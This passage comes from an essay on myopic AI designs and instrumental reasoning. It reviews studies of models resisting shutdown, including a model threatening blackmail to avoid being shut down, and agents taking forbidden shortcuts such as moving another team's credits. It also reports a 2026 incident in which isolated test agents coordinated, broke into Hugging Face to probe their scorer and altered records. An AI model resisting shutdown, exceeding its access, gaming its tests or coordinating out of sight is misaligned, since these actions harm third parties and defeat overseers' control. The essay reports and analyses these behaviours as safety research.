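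A commenter on the essay argued that requiring the agent to always think it knows who it is isn't enough, because it could be certain that it is in a simulation. Its designers would need it to believe something much more specific, roughly that people built it and that no other intelligence arranged those people's world. The commenter doubted that anyone can yet control an agent's beliefs that precisely. The essay suggests that BoMAI might avoid the problem by planning with only its most probable world-model, but the commenter replied that this fails if that model describes a simulation.

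Another commenter was more hopeful that training could prevent copies from cooperating. Common training methods reinforce the actions that earned reward, so an agent that seeks reward should learn to defect against copies if it plays enough of these games in training. Methods that select among whole agents could restore cooperation, as population-based training did in work by Krueger and colleagues.

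The essay's last problem limits what a short horizon can achieve. For any sequence of actions, some one-step goal makes each action the best choice. An agent could care only about today and want, today, to leave the button alone. According to the essay, such goals are unlikely to arise because training would have to reach them by steps that each improved performance. The ten-day agent that counted only day 1 left its switch alone because its goal was that day's work. If its one-day goal had been to disable the switch, it would have done so.

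### Telling a model to stop

Nobody can yet read a network's goals directly and reliably, so researchers mostly infer them from behaviour. The best-known tests concern shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by David Thorstad, summarises a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it answered later problems anyway.

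The three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced its rate to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter standard, counting a run as a failure unless the model immediately requested the next task and so triggered the shutdown. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

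| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down, after you have submitted your answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. No failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could matter for a system that runs millions of times. The DeepMind researchers don't claim that their wording would work in other settings.

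They concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions and were trying to finish the maths, not to survive. Gemini may also have suspected a puzzle in some runs. In a third of the failures without a warning, and in 89% of those with one, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

A reader objected that this explanation concedes the main point, because a model that resists shutdown in order to finish a task is following exactly the reasoning that instrumental convergence describes. The reader argued that an explicit instruction only outweighs this reasoning, and expected the reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that a model can see shutdown as an obstacle to its current task without having learned in training to preserve itself in general. He thought that seeing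 shutdown as an obstacle was enough to explain the results.

The last row of the table is the most informative on this point. Once the answers are in, the model gains nothing by staying on, and it stops. The ten-day agent would be expected to do the same if it had already collected all its reward. The result is evidence against the model valuing survival for its own sake, but not against it valuing survival as a means to other goals.

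Thorstad is more sceptical. He points out that the maths task was one task in one study and involved no significant harm, that resistance to clear instructions came mostly from Grok 4, and that DeepMind's clearer wording removed it in the models DeepMind tested. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. They do less to discount the finding that three capable models resisted shutdown when nobody had told them in advance to accept it.

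Other tests are harder to interpret, though some produce more dramatic behaviour. Thorstad also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between the words KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios, and cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive or an intention to survive.

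### Shortcuts with and without a use

A better test of instrumental reasoning would change how useful a forbidden strategy is and hold everything else fixed. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes close. The study used seven office-like tasks for agents working in a computer terminal, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or submitting an analysis before a machine shuts down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with the shutdown controls. Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, 1,680 runs in total.

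The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Each condition had 210 runs, and the rates below are calculated from the reported counts and differences.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official route open, critical stakes | 1.9% |
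| Vague policy, official route open | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Telling the models that the stakes were critical did not change how often they took the shortcut. Making the shortcut useless almost eliminated its use, even though it was still allowed, and making it the only way to finish raised the rate about ninefold. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's account, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the work unfinished.

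This result is encouraging for the idea of making a strategy useless instead of forbidding it. But the experimenters made the shortcut useless by changing the task, not by giving the model a new prior or utility function. The shortcut in this comparison was also permitted, so the result shows that usefulness affects what models do, but not that it drives disobedience. The blocked condition is similarly limited, because its results also depend on whether the model is able to carry out the shortcut.

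Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found little sign of planning against the user. With a model's help, they reviewed the 86 cases and judged that 83 were attempts to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. The tasks were short, and the study didn't compare models trained with different horizons, so it doesn't show whether a shorter horizon would have lowered the rates.

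### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during security tests at OpenAI, a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In August, two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

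OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a specified flaw in a program. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Early reports gave a simple motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had a model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and counted every motive it detected:

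| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing facilities or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two accounts overlap, since most agents also hoped to find solutions. But many were already confident that their task had no solution, and about 60 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

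### How a goal inside a test reaches outside it

This can happen even if the agent cares about nothing after its test. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and nothing later counts. An agent with an impossible task expects 0 from honest work. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that another company's systems hold information that would let it pass, searching them is worth 0.05, regardless of the damage to that company. But if an agent had an 80% chance of passing honestly, and the same search took enough time to cut that chance to 70%, searching would lower its expected score.

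A horizon limits how late a reward can come and still count, but not where the agent can act to obtain it. This is why BoMAI needs a sealed room as well as a short episode. At OpenAI, some tests lasted for days, and the agents could reach outside while the tests were still running, so anything outside that might affect the score was useful to them. Some of their tasks were also impossible, which blocked the official route, and that kind of block produced the most shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*.

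The agents were also wrong about what would help them. They had already worked out answers by improper means, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check, and submitting the answers would have earned a perfect score. Agents choose actions they expect to be useful, so these agents attacked even though the attack was useless for its main purpose.

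A desire for a good score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Agents passed their notes to others as their runs were ending, and some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task to gain information for the group. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then decided that its prospects were already close to nothing and that the sacrifice was rational. Others described such help as altruistic.

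This resembles the cooperation between copies in *Open Problems with Myopia*, though perhaps only superficially. An OpenAI researcher noted that some training had taught agents to collaborate, and they may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI has said agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs.

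The evidence about motives has other weaknesses. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had altered, apparently in small tests. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of its motives.

No one has reported that these agents were trained with MONA, DReST, a correction term or any similar design, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the research model. The incident therefore can't show that such a design fails or that one would have prevented the attack. The agents sought access and information while accepting the end of their own runs. Making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown would not, by itself, have removed its reason to look for the scorer.
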